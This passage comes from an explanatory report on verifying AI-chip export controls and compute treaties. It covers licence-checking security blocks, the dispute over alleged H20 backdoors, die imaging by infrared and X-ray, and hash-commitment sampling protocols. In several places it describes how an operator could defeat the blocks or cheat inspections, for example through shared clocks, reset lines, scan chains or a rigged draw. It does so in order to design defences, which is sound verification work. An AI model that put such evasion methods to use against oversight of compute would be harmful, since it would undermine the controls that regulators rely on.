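Random checks of individual blocks work only if an operator has to defeat the blocks one by one. But the blocks may share a clock, a reset signal, a power supply and test wiring, and a change to one of these might affect them all. The inspector could trace hundreds of blocks, find them all intact, and miss the change elsewhere on the die.

Scan chains, for example, are extra connections that string a chip's registers together so that the factory can load test patterns and read the results, as the hardware designer Andrew Huang explains in bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. If the allowance counters were part of a scan chain that still worked after the chip left the factory, someone might be able to load a large allowance without a licence.

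Petrie describes a version of the block that records each used licence by setting an antifuse. This takes a high voltage, which would probably come from another shared part, a circuit that serves several blocks. Petrie acknowledges that someone might disable that circuit. A block that could no longer record a used licence might accept the same one again, unless it first checked that the record had changed.

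The inspector could trace each shared signal back to its source, but a mathematical proof would deal with most of them more quickly. The proposal already treats the circuits that carry nonces and licences as untrusted, so nobody has to inspect them. An engineer could treat everything outside the block the same way by listing the wires that cross its border and proving that no combination of signals on them can raise the allowance without a valid signature. If the proof succeeds, it doesn't matter what is at the other end of those wires. The proof would not cover disturbances in the supply voltage, for which Petrie suggests adding detector circuits.

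A block's design may also have been flawed from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, partly because most high-performance chips do not seem to undergo attack tests by leading outside experts. If someone found a flaw after the chips were in use, millions of them might need replacing.

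### China's question about the H20

The owner of a chip with an off-switch has security concerns too. Petrie says that the blocks must not let anyone stop legitimate work or smuggle data out of the chip. The second requirement is hard to verify because the owner would have to send the nonces out of the data centre, and random numbers look the same as encrypted data. For 10,000 nonces of 128 bits, this comes to 160 kilobytes. (The paper estimates about 10 kilobytes, which would be right for several hundred blocks.)

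China raised similar concerns about a chip whose maker says it has no off-switch. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and provide documents. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The regulator also cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Its statement did not name the experts or describe a circuit.

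Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not usually considered a penalty under Chinese law. According to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, a social media account with reported links to Chinese state television then claimed that hardware back doors could shut the H20 down remotely.

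In August, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* repeated the denial and argued that chips should never have such features. It compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia's main objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. This is only partly true of the security blocks, because an attacker would have to defeat thousands of them, but it applies much better to the authoriser's private key. A thief with the key could unlock every chip, and if someone destroyed all copies of the key, the chips would stop working for good. Petrie would keep backups in several places and require several parties to sign each licence.

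In December 2025 TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described optional tracking software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that by early December 2026 Nvidia had decided to make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some cloud providers outside the United States. A compulsory tool no longer fits the company's August 2025 post, which defended optional software under the user's control. But a tool that reports a chip's location does not show that anyone can shut the chip down.

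The same is true of the US Chip Security Act, which has been before Congress since May 2025. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), it would make chips locatable without giving anyone a way to disable them. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence. He also says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could implement the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

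In January 2026, China restricted imports of the H200, which uses the same die as the H20. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security as only one of several possible motives. By August, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The dispute now matters less commercially, but nobody appears to have published an examination of the H20 that would settle it.

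### What could be on the die

Chinese laboratories can buy and destroy as many H20s as they need, but they don't have Nvidia's layout file. If they know how to trigger a back door, shutting down an H20 in front of witnesses would be the most convincing proof that it exists. Nvidia has no equivalent way to show that there is no back door.

Even without the file, a laboratory could image the same regions of the H20 and the H100, which use the same die design, and look for differences. A circuit that Nvidia had added only for China would require different masks, so the layouts would differ. If the dies matched, any circuit that could shut down Chinese data centres would also be in American ones, which would make the allegation less plausible without disproving it. The comparison wouldn't cover the firmware, and the fuses differ between chips anyway.

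What else a laboratory would need depends on the form of the suspected back door.

| Suspected back door | What an image of the die could show | What else the laboratory would need |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared extra processor | A block of logic with its own memory | A list of all declared processors and their locations |
| Different instructions for an existing processor | Nothing | The firmware, and knowledge of who can sign a new version |
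| A small circuit that reacts to a secret number | A few cells among billions | The complete netlist, the firmware and a trusted specification |

The list of processors is essential because a modern graphics chip has many small ones. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), each Nvidia graphics processor reportedly has 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design. These cores probably handle tasks such as chip management and security. If a laboratory reported finding a second processor inside an H20, it would most likely have found one of these cores.

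An off-switch in firmware might not require any new hardware. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed one that needs only three common features: a check that the firmware is genuine, protection against reinstalling an older version, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, and Petrie estimated that chips with these features could support the off-switch within a year. A chip can therefore have all the hardware for a remote off-switch but no back door, if its firmware contains no such function. The Chinese regulator's claim about mature technology and Nvidia's denial could thus both be accurate.

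### Measuring the space for hidden logic

Surveying the whole die is a reasonable way to look for an undeclared processor. A small processor with 16 kibibytes of memory would have about a million transistors. At the H100's average density, it would fill a square 100 micrometres on a side, or about 10,000 pixels in a photograph with one-micrometre resolution. Its memory should stand out as a regular patch. If the analyst can match every patch of that size to a declared function, no such processor is on the die.

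Inspectors can do the survey without ruining the chip. Huang (2023) introduced IRIS, a method that photographs a die through its back using infrared light at a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres and a slightly modified digital camera. An automated version takes seconds per square millimetre. Inspectors can use IRIS to count processor cores and memory arrays on the same chip that the owner will use, but at this wavelength it can't resolve the upper wiring or the individual transistors of a modern die.

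The smallest addition that imaging can rule out depends on the process node. On a 130-nanometre chip, an analyst has a reasonable chance of counting all the gates. On a 22-nanometre chip, imaging can limit any extra logic to a couple of dozen flip-flops. Much of a die may consist of filler cells, because wiring often takes up more room than logic. If the analyst can't distinguish filler cells from working cells in the image, the analyst has to count them as possible hiding places.

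bunnie studios describes how a scan-chain test can cover what the images miss. The test checks whether small groups of gates respond correctly to known patterns. On its own it proves little, because an altered chip could detect the test and give the right answers until it ended. But to do this, the chip would need extra gates to hold an honest copy of the original circuit and switch between the two. Tampering is impossible if

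U < L

where U is the most extra logic that the images allow and L is the least that would be needed to cheat the test. Testers can increase L by splitting the chain into segments and sending each one patterns that are unpredictable from the others. They can also run the test so fast that only nearby gates could respond in time.

On the most advanced chips, L would have to be in the hundreds of gates. Huang has not yet found a way to prove a value for L and describes the combined method as probabilistic. Nvidia would also have to cooperate, since manufacturers keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before selling a chip. They have good reason to disable it, because a working chain can reveal everything stored in the chip's registers. Huang suggests letting the buyer run the test once and then disable the chain permanently, which would also suit a chip with an off-switch.

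The amount of hidden memory is easier to bound because memory arrays are regular. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunnie studios, 2026) reports that infrared images of a 22-nanometre chip can't show single memory cells but can put bounds on how many bits an array holds. Software can remove unwanted code by overwriting all documented memory, but it can't overwrite memory that the designer left out of the documentation. Comparing the number of bits estimated from the images with the documented total could reveal such memory.

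### Why a small change is harder to exclude

A circuit triggered by one particular 64-bit number might need only about a thousand transistors, which would occupy ten square micrometres at the H100's density. Testing the chip wouldn't help much, because someone trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 300 years on average to hit the right one. A survey at one-micrometre resolution would also miss the circuit.

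With a complete and correct netlist, an engineer could trace back from the signals that can stop the compute units, such as their clock and reset, and list every input or stored value that affects those signals. This would reveal any circuit waiting for a secret number, and it is far less work than understanding the whole chip. But the signals would probably trace back to some of the RISC-V cores that manage the chip, whose behavior depends on their firmware. The engineer would then need the firmware in readable form and proof that the chip runs that version. Every firmware update would require a new review.

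The engineer would also need a specification to decide which of the listed signals are legitimate. Overheating or a command from the owner should be able to stop a chip. A command from the manufacturer might be a normal maintenance function or a back door, depending on what the buyer agreed to. Nvidia would normally write the specification, but in this dispute it is the accused. The buyer would therefore want to negotiate a complete list of the permitted ways to stop the chip and who controls each one.

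Even the netlist may not be complete evidence, because some changes in doping don't appear in ordinary images. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues did make such changes visible, however, in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014).

### Clearing a chip or limiting what it could hide

Some experts think that no examination can clear a chip completely. This view goes back at least to the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report for the Pentagon, which said that trust can't be added to a chip after fabrication and that reverse engineering can't be relied on to find unwanted changes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) concluded that no defence is practical against an attacker with essentially unlimited control over manufacturing.

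Others prefer to measure how much could remain hidden. Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had just awarded three contracts in a programme to quantify how far a given chip could be trusted. Huang's work with infrared images has a similar aim. He also argues that even imperfect inspection makes attackers less willing to invest in hidden circuits if the risk of getting caught is credible.

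The second approach is more useful for a treaty about computing power. Hidden arithmetic circuits take up space in proportion to the work they do, so limiting their size also limits how much work they can do. The security blocks were designed to have the same property, provided that no shared signal can override them. The inspector can then accept that a few blocks might be faulty.

A limit on the size of any hidden circuit would not reassure China about the H20, because a thousand transistors could be enough to stop the whole chip. Chinese data centres could instead limit a back door's effect by blocking the chip's contact with outside networks. This would keep out remote commands, but it would not stop a circuit that waits for a certain date or number of operations. Buying from several manufacturers would also limit how much computing power a single back door could take away.

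It would also help to design chips for inspection. *Baochip-1x*, from Huang's bunnie studios, is a security chip with a mostly open design, made on TSMC's 22-nanometre process. An AI processor needs a much denser process, but a separate chip that checked its licences would not, and inspectors could examine that chip far more thoroughly. But the processor would then depend on one external signal for permission to run. An operator who imitated that signal would unlock the whole processor at once, which Petrie wanted to prevent by spreading thousands of blocks across the die.

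## Choosing regions the operator cannot predict

Random checks work only if the operator doesn't know in advance where the inspector will look. Otherwise, the operator could alter only the parts of the die that won't be inspected. The operator also worries that an inspector who can choose any region might ask for the parts of the design most worth stealing.

No AI treaty has used such a procedure, so this hypothetical example draws on proposals for nuclear arms control and computer security. The treaty requires every chip of one model to match a layout that the operator has declared. The die measures 800 square millimetres, and the inspector can image 400 squares of it, each 0.1 millimetres on a side, on every layer.

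### Fixing the layout without showing it

The operator's software first divides the layout file into 80,000 tiles of that size. At the H100's density, each tile holds about a million transistors. The operator has to commit to the contents of all 80,000 tiles before learning which ones the inspector will see, but doesn't want to hand over the whole design.

A cryptographic hash function makes this possible. It turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. For each tile, the operator joins the layout, the tile's coordinates and a long random number, and hashes the result. The coordinates prevent the operator from later presenting one tile as another. The random number keeps the contents secret, because without it an inspector could guess that a tile contained only filler cells, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

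The operator then combines the hashes in a hash tree by joining them in pairs and hashing the result of each join, which halves the number of hashes. After 17 rounds, one hash remains, called the root. The operator gives the inspector this 32-byte number as a commitment to the whole layout, since moving a single wire in any tile would change it.

To open one tile, the operator sends the tile's layout and random number, and the 17 hashes the inspector needs to recalculate the path from that tile to the root. These hashes add only 544 bytes and reveal nothing about the other tiles.

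In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) designed such a tree for a possible declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites. They expected only 100 to 200 sites, but the tree has a commitment for each of 151,200 points on a map grid, including the empty ones, so it doesn't show where the sites are. North Korea could hand over the root at the start of negotiations and open one location at a time as the talks progressed. A complete list would give the United States a set of targets, much as a complete layout would give a rival a chip design.

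Rival states may also distrust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a tracking system that combines American and Russian functions and stays secure as long as either one does. Each new commitment builds on the previous one, so a state can't rewrite old records. A chip designer who revised a layout could link the new root to the old one in the same way. The project team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but the system is still a proposal.

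### Drawing the dies and the tiles

The operator next puts a lot of 10,000 finished chips into a storeroom and gives the inspector a list of their serial numbers. Both sides then seal the door. Nuclear facilities submit similar itemised lists of their material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which compares them with what its inspectors find on site. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) rates a hardware list for AI data centres as hard to introduce at present, because no international body has the power to demand one.

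Both sides now need a random number that neither of them controls, called the seed. Each side picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers and hash the two together to get the seed. Neither side can predict the seed as long as the other chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal.

Whoever reveals last knows the seed before the other side, and might back out if they dislike the result. The treaty should therefore count an operator's refusal as a failed inspection. Alternatively, the two sides could add a number from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues numbers nobody can predict. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, workshop notes on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, suggests registering every chip in a batch and using a beacon to choose which ones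 a laboratory takes apart. The beacon would also assign the remaining chips to buyers, which would make it hard to send an altered chip to a particular customer. The participants did not finish a protocol.

To select dies and tiles, both sides hash the seed together with 1, then with 2, and so on, and convert each result into a serial number or a tile number. In this example, the first eight results select four dies to image and four sister dies to keep for disputes. The next 400 select tiles.

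The operator opens those 400 tiles and no others, which reveals 0.5% of the layout. An operator who can't produce a tile that matches the root fails the inspection. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes the same rule for checking what AI data centres compute. Monitoring devices would record hashes of the network traffic, and the operator would later have to produce the data behind a random selection of them. The data would go into an isolated room at the operator's site, and only a verdict would leave it. A treaty could handle the 400 tiles the same way if the operator refused to let even 0.5% of the layout leave the building.

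The laboratory then images the tiles and compares them with the layout. The tiles cover four square millimetres, about the same area as Petrie's 10,000 security blocks, so the slow microscope would again need less than six days to image 30 layers.

The draw is useful only if certain steps come before it.

| Step that must come before the draw | What the operator could do if it came afterwards |
|---|---|
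| Making the dies | Alter only the tiles that nobody will image |
| Committing to the layout | Edit the file to match the chosen tiles of an altered die |
| Sealing and listing the lot | Put clean chips under the chosen serial numbers |

Exchanging hashes before numbers is just as important. Suppose the operator had altered 1% of the tiles and saw the inspector's number before choosing its own. A random draw of 400 tiles misses every altered tile about 1.8% of the time, so the operator would need to try only about 56 numbers, on average, to find one that produced such a draw. A computer could do that in a fraction of a second.

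### What 400 tiles can detect

Let *N* be the number of tiles on the die, *m* the number of altered tiles and *k* the number imaged. The first tile drawn is clean with probability (*N* − *m*)/*N*. If it is clean, there are *N* − 1 tiles left, of which *N* − *m* − 1 are clean, and so on. The chance that at least one of the *k* tiles is altered is therefore

P = 1 − (*N* − *m*)/*N* × (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *m* − *k* + 1)/(*N* − *k* + 1)

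If the inspector images only a small part of the die, all these fractions are close to 1 − *m*/*N*, and the result is close to the earlier rule of thumb for random places:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ

| Altered tiles out of 80,000 | Chance that 400 tiles include one | Tiles needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 76,000 |
| 80 (0.1%) | 33% | 2,940 |
| 800 (1%) | 98% | 298 |
| 8,000 (10%) | Almost 100% | 29 |

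If a tenth of the die is altered, imaging 44 randomly chosen tiles gives a 99% chance of including at least one altered tile. The number would hardly change for a die twice the size with the same share altered.

These are the chances of imaging an altered tile, not of noticing the alteration. If the comparison detects only half of the altered tiles imaged, the chance of catching at least one of 800 altered tiles falls from 98% to 87%. If the alteration doesn't show up in the images, imaging more tiles won't help.

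Even a modest chance of detection can deter an operator who wants to stay in the treaty. Cankaya borrows cryptography's idea of a covert adversary, a cheater who has to remain hidden. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. The loss has to be about three times the gain if the chance is 33%, but 200 times the gain if it is 0.5%, as for a single tile, and a loss that large is hard to guarantee. Repeated inspections raise the chance of detection, so five independent inspections with a 33% chance each would expose the operator 87% of the time, provided the alteration stayed in production throughout.

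### Many small tiles or a few large ones

The inspector can also choose the size of the tiles. Suppose a forbidden block fills one square millimetre, or exactly 100 of the 80,000 tiles. Imaging 400 tiles gives a 39% chance of finding it. If the inspector divided the same four square millimetres of imaging into 40,000 tiles, each 10 micrometres on a side, at least one would almost certainly land in the block.

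Smaller tiles don't help the inspector find a single altered cell. The inspector still images 0.5% of the die, so the chance of including that cell is still 0.5%.

Smaller tiles also take longer to image. If the microscope needs one second to move to each tile and focus, 40,000 tiles add 11 hours per layer, more than twice the time spent recording images. A square 10 micrometres wide holds only about 10,000 transistors, and most of its wires lead out of the picture, so an analyst can compare it with the layout but can't easily tell what it does. Tiles 0.1 millimetres wide suit an inspector who also wants to recognise circuits, while smaller ones are better for finding large areas that don't match.

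### Uniform, stratified and suspicion-led choice

The calculations so far assume a uniform draw, in which every tile is equally likely. Such a draw usually covers the die unevenly. If the die consists of 400 blocks of 200 tiles each, a uniform draw of 400 tiles will miss about 147 blocks entirely.

In a stratified draw, the inspector takes one random tile from each block. This is certain to find an alteration that fills a whole block, while a uniform draw has a 63% chance of finding it. An operator who knew the boundaries might place the alteration where four blocks meet, with 50 altered tiles in each, but the chance of detection would still be 68%. The two sides could also use the seed to shift the boundaries. If the altered tiles are scattered thinly over the die, stratifying makes almost no difference.

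The blocks don't have to be the same size or get the same number of tiles. The circuits that check a chip's licence and distribute its clock might occupy 100 tiles, and a uniform draw of 400 has only a 39% chance of including any of them. If the inspector reserves 20 tiles for this area, the chance of finding a single altered tile there rises from 0.5% to 20%.

The inspector can also choose tiles on suspicion, when a survey, a tip or a difference between two chips points to them. Philippe and colleagues include a similar step for North Korea. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would open that part of the tree to prove whether the declaration included it. Under the scheme in the Flashbots notes, whistleblowers could nominate chips for analysis if they put down a deposit, which should discourage frivolous claims.

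Choosing regions because they look suspicious works well against a careless operator, but poorly against one who can predict which circuits the inspector will suspect. That operator can put an alteration somewhere that looks unimportant, such as the edge of a cache. An inspector who used all 400 tiles on suspicious regions would miss it.

Sampling from both the whole die and a list of suspicious tiles leaves no such safe place. Suppose the inspector draws 200 tiles from the whole die and another 200 from a list of 2,000 suspicious tiles. A single altered tile on the list has about a 10% chance of being imaged. An operator who avoided the listed tiles and altered 800 others would still face an 87% chance of detection. Publishing these proportions would do little harm, because the operator would not know the seed. The inspector should keep the list secret until both sides have sealed the lot,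 and the treaty should limit the list's length so that the inspector can't use it as a pretext for collecting the design.

### Imaging different tiles on different dies

Since dies from one set of masks carry the same pattern, the inspector can image 100 tiles on each of four dies and treat the result as 400 tiles of a single die. Four laboratories can work in parallel, and a laboratory that ruins a layer loses only a quarter of the evidence. With enough dies, the inspector could cover the whole layout without stripping any one die perfectly from edge to edge.

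This reasoning fails if there is a second mask set, because the inspector can no longer combine regions from different dies as if they came from one die. Suppose half the lot comes from masks with 800 altered tiles and the other half from clean masks. If the inspector images 400 tiles on one die, the chance of detection falls from 98% to 49%, since the die is clean half the time. Spreading the same 400 tiles over four dies raises it to 78%. If only 1% of the lot comes from the altered masks, four dies will include at least one altered die only 4% of the time, however many tiles the inspector images.

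A mask has room for only one die of 800 square millimetres, but it can hold several copies of a smaller die, and someone could alter just one of them. For smaller dies, the inspector should therefore treat each position on the mask as if it were a separate mask set.

Fab records can show how many mask sets exist, if the inspector trusts the records. The inspector can also image a few of the same tiles on all four dies. A difference not caused by damage would show that the masks differ, but a match would give no information about the other tiles. The product name doesn't establish that chips share a mask set, since Huawei has apparently sold dies from two foundries as the Ascend 910B. To find a rare second version, the inspector has to examine many more chips, so needs a method that doesn't destroy them.

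### Infrared photographs of many chips

The most practical method for this is again infrared photography. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes experiments in which each pixel covered between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometres. The lower figure is close to the limit for this kind of light. At that resolution, a tile 0.1 millimetres on each side would cover about 7,800 pixels, enough to show the texture of the logic as well as the memory blocks. Even on chips made with processes below 10 nanometres, Huang expects to determine the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns.

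The chip can stay on its circuit board, but the package has to leave the back of the silicon exposed. Many large processors sit face down in their packages, so the inspector may only have to remove the cooler and any lid. Polishing the back gives much clearer pictures, and a treaty could require polished backs on future chips.

At five seconds per square millimetre, the automated version would take just over an hour to photograph an 800-square-millimetre die, so one machine could photograph 300 chips in two weeks. If 1% of the chips in the lot had a visibly different layout, the 300 would very probably include at least one of them. The inspector could then add that chip to the dies for imaging and return the others intact.

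A survey can also suggest tiles. Software could compare the compute units on one die and list where they differ in brightness or texture. bunnie studios divides the work in a similar way when looking for hidden memory. An infrared image of a 22-nanometre chip clearly shows extra columns in a memory block, but might miss a single extra row added by someone with special access to the fab. An electron microscope can then examine any suspicious-looking block.

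Becker's *Open-IRIS* describes a low-cost infrared system with a fully open design, so both sides could own the equipment and neither would have to rely on a machine the other had built.

### Zooming in with X-rays

X-rays pass through the whole stack of metal layers and can show much smaller structures. In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam illuminates a series of overlapping spots, a detector records how the chip scatters the rays, and software calculates an image from the patterns. An early version required a small piece of the chip that the beam could reach from every side. The Paul Scherrer Institut's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* explains that the analyst therefore had to choose the region and cut it out before the measurement.

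The Swiss institute's researchers removed this restriction in 2019 by tilting the sample's rotation axis, which let them mount a whole chip made on a 16-nanometre process. They took a coarse overview, then selected a small region for a detailed scan in the same instrument. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) gives the scan times and predicts what a brighter X-ray source and better optics could achieve.

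| Survey | Resolution | Area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated infrared | About 1 micrometre | Whole die | Seconds per mm² |
| X-ray overview, 2019 | 500 nm | 0.3 × 0.3 mm | 30 hours |
| X-ray detail, 2019 | 19 nm | Circle 0.04 mm across | 60 hours |
| X-ray, predicted | 50 nm | 1 × 1 mm | Under 30 hours |

At the 2019 speeds, an overview of an 800-square-millimetre die would take 30 years, and a detailed scan of one 0.1-millimetre tile would take 20 days. The die would also have been too large for the instrument, which could examine an area of at most 12 by 12 millimetres. Even at the predicted speed, the whole die would take up to 2.7 years. X-rays are therefore unsuitable for surveying a large processor, but useful for closely examining a region that other evidence has made suspicious.

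Holler and colleagues also tested the comparison with a design file by replacing a small part of one wiring layer in the file with a fake pattern. Their software found where the file and the X-ray images disagreed, and it could also detect an area where the wires were missing. They note that the same instrument can detect traces of the elements used for doping, which might help detect changes that leave the wiring untouched.

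Imaging resolution has improved faster than the area that can be imaged. *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Fattaruso) reports a 4-nanometre-resolution image that took 40 hours of data collection, which could in theory fall to one hour. But in 2025 some of the same researchers still thought X-ray methods were too slow for large-scale chip inspection. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) hope to save time by exploiting chips' flat layers.

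Access is another limitation, because the best images come from synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators the size of a large building. China now has a powerful one, where *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometres. The researchers focused the beam with mirrors, one of the improvements Holler and colleagues had recommended, but they imaged a test chart rather than a chip. Others are trying to do without a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) concerns faster X-ray imaging in an ordinary laboratory.

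### Settling a dispute with a sister die

The laboratory might report that a cell in tile 31,407 differs from the layout, and the operator might reply that the laboratory damaged it. Such disagreements would be common. At the false-alarm rate from the 28-nanometre test chip, 400 tiles would produce about 6,000 alarms, which would take 17 hours to check by eye at ten seconds each. Most would come from dirt or blurred images, but a few might remain unclear.

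Cankaya warns that the threat of inspection stops deterring cheating if a cheater can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every technical error as a violation. The parties need to agree beforehand on a series of further checks that ends in a decision.

The next check uses the sister dies. Because they were chosen with the same seed as the others, the operator had no chance to prepare them, and both sides have kept them under seal since. If the disputed spot is small, a synchrotron can image it while the sister die is still whole. Otherwise, a second laboratory strips the die while observers from both sides watch. If the difference appears again, it is probably in the masks, unless it is an imaging error that recurs on every die.

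A difference that doesn't appear again is harder to interpret. The first laboratory may have damaged its die, or the die may have come from a second mask set. By then, the layer in question no longer exists. The Flashbots notes raise this problem and suggest doing the analysis in public, like a recount of votes. They also point out that a half-destroyed chip can no longer prove its identity electronically. Observers should therefore photograph the serial number before anyone opens the package. Both sides should also receive a hash of every image as the microscope records it, so that nobody can change the pictures later unnoticed.

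### Testing the laboratory

A laboratory might also report a clean result without doing the work. The Flashbots notes propose mixing deliberately altered chips into the batch, committing to a list of them, and revealing the list after the laboratory reports. But the manufacturer would have to make the altered chips. The participants could not decide what should happen if the laboratory failed to flag one, because the laboratory might have been lazy or the manufacturer might have lied about altering it.

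Changing the layout instead of the chip avoids both difficulties. Moos did this in the 2023 study of four test chips. In the illustration, the inspector would check the 400 opened tiles against the root, secretly change a few cells in 20 of them, and send all 400 to the laboratory. The laboratory should report a mismatch in each of the 20. Nobody could later deny the changes, because only the original tiles match the root. A laboratory that generated its images from the supplied layout instead of using the microscope would also fail, because its images would contain the planted changes and show no mismatches.

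The planted changes should resemble the ones the inspector fears, including swaps between similar cells. A laboratory that notices 70% of such changes has less than a 3% chance of finding all ten in a test with ten planted changes. A laboratory that finds all 20 in a test with 20 might still miss up to 14% of such changes, at 95% confidence, so the inspector should lower the calculated chance of detection accordingly.
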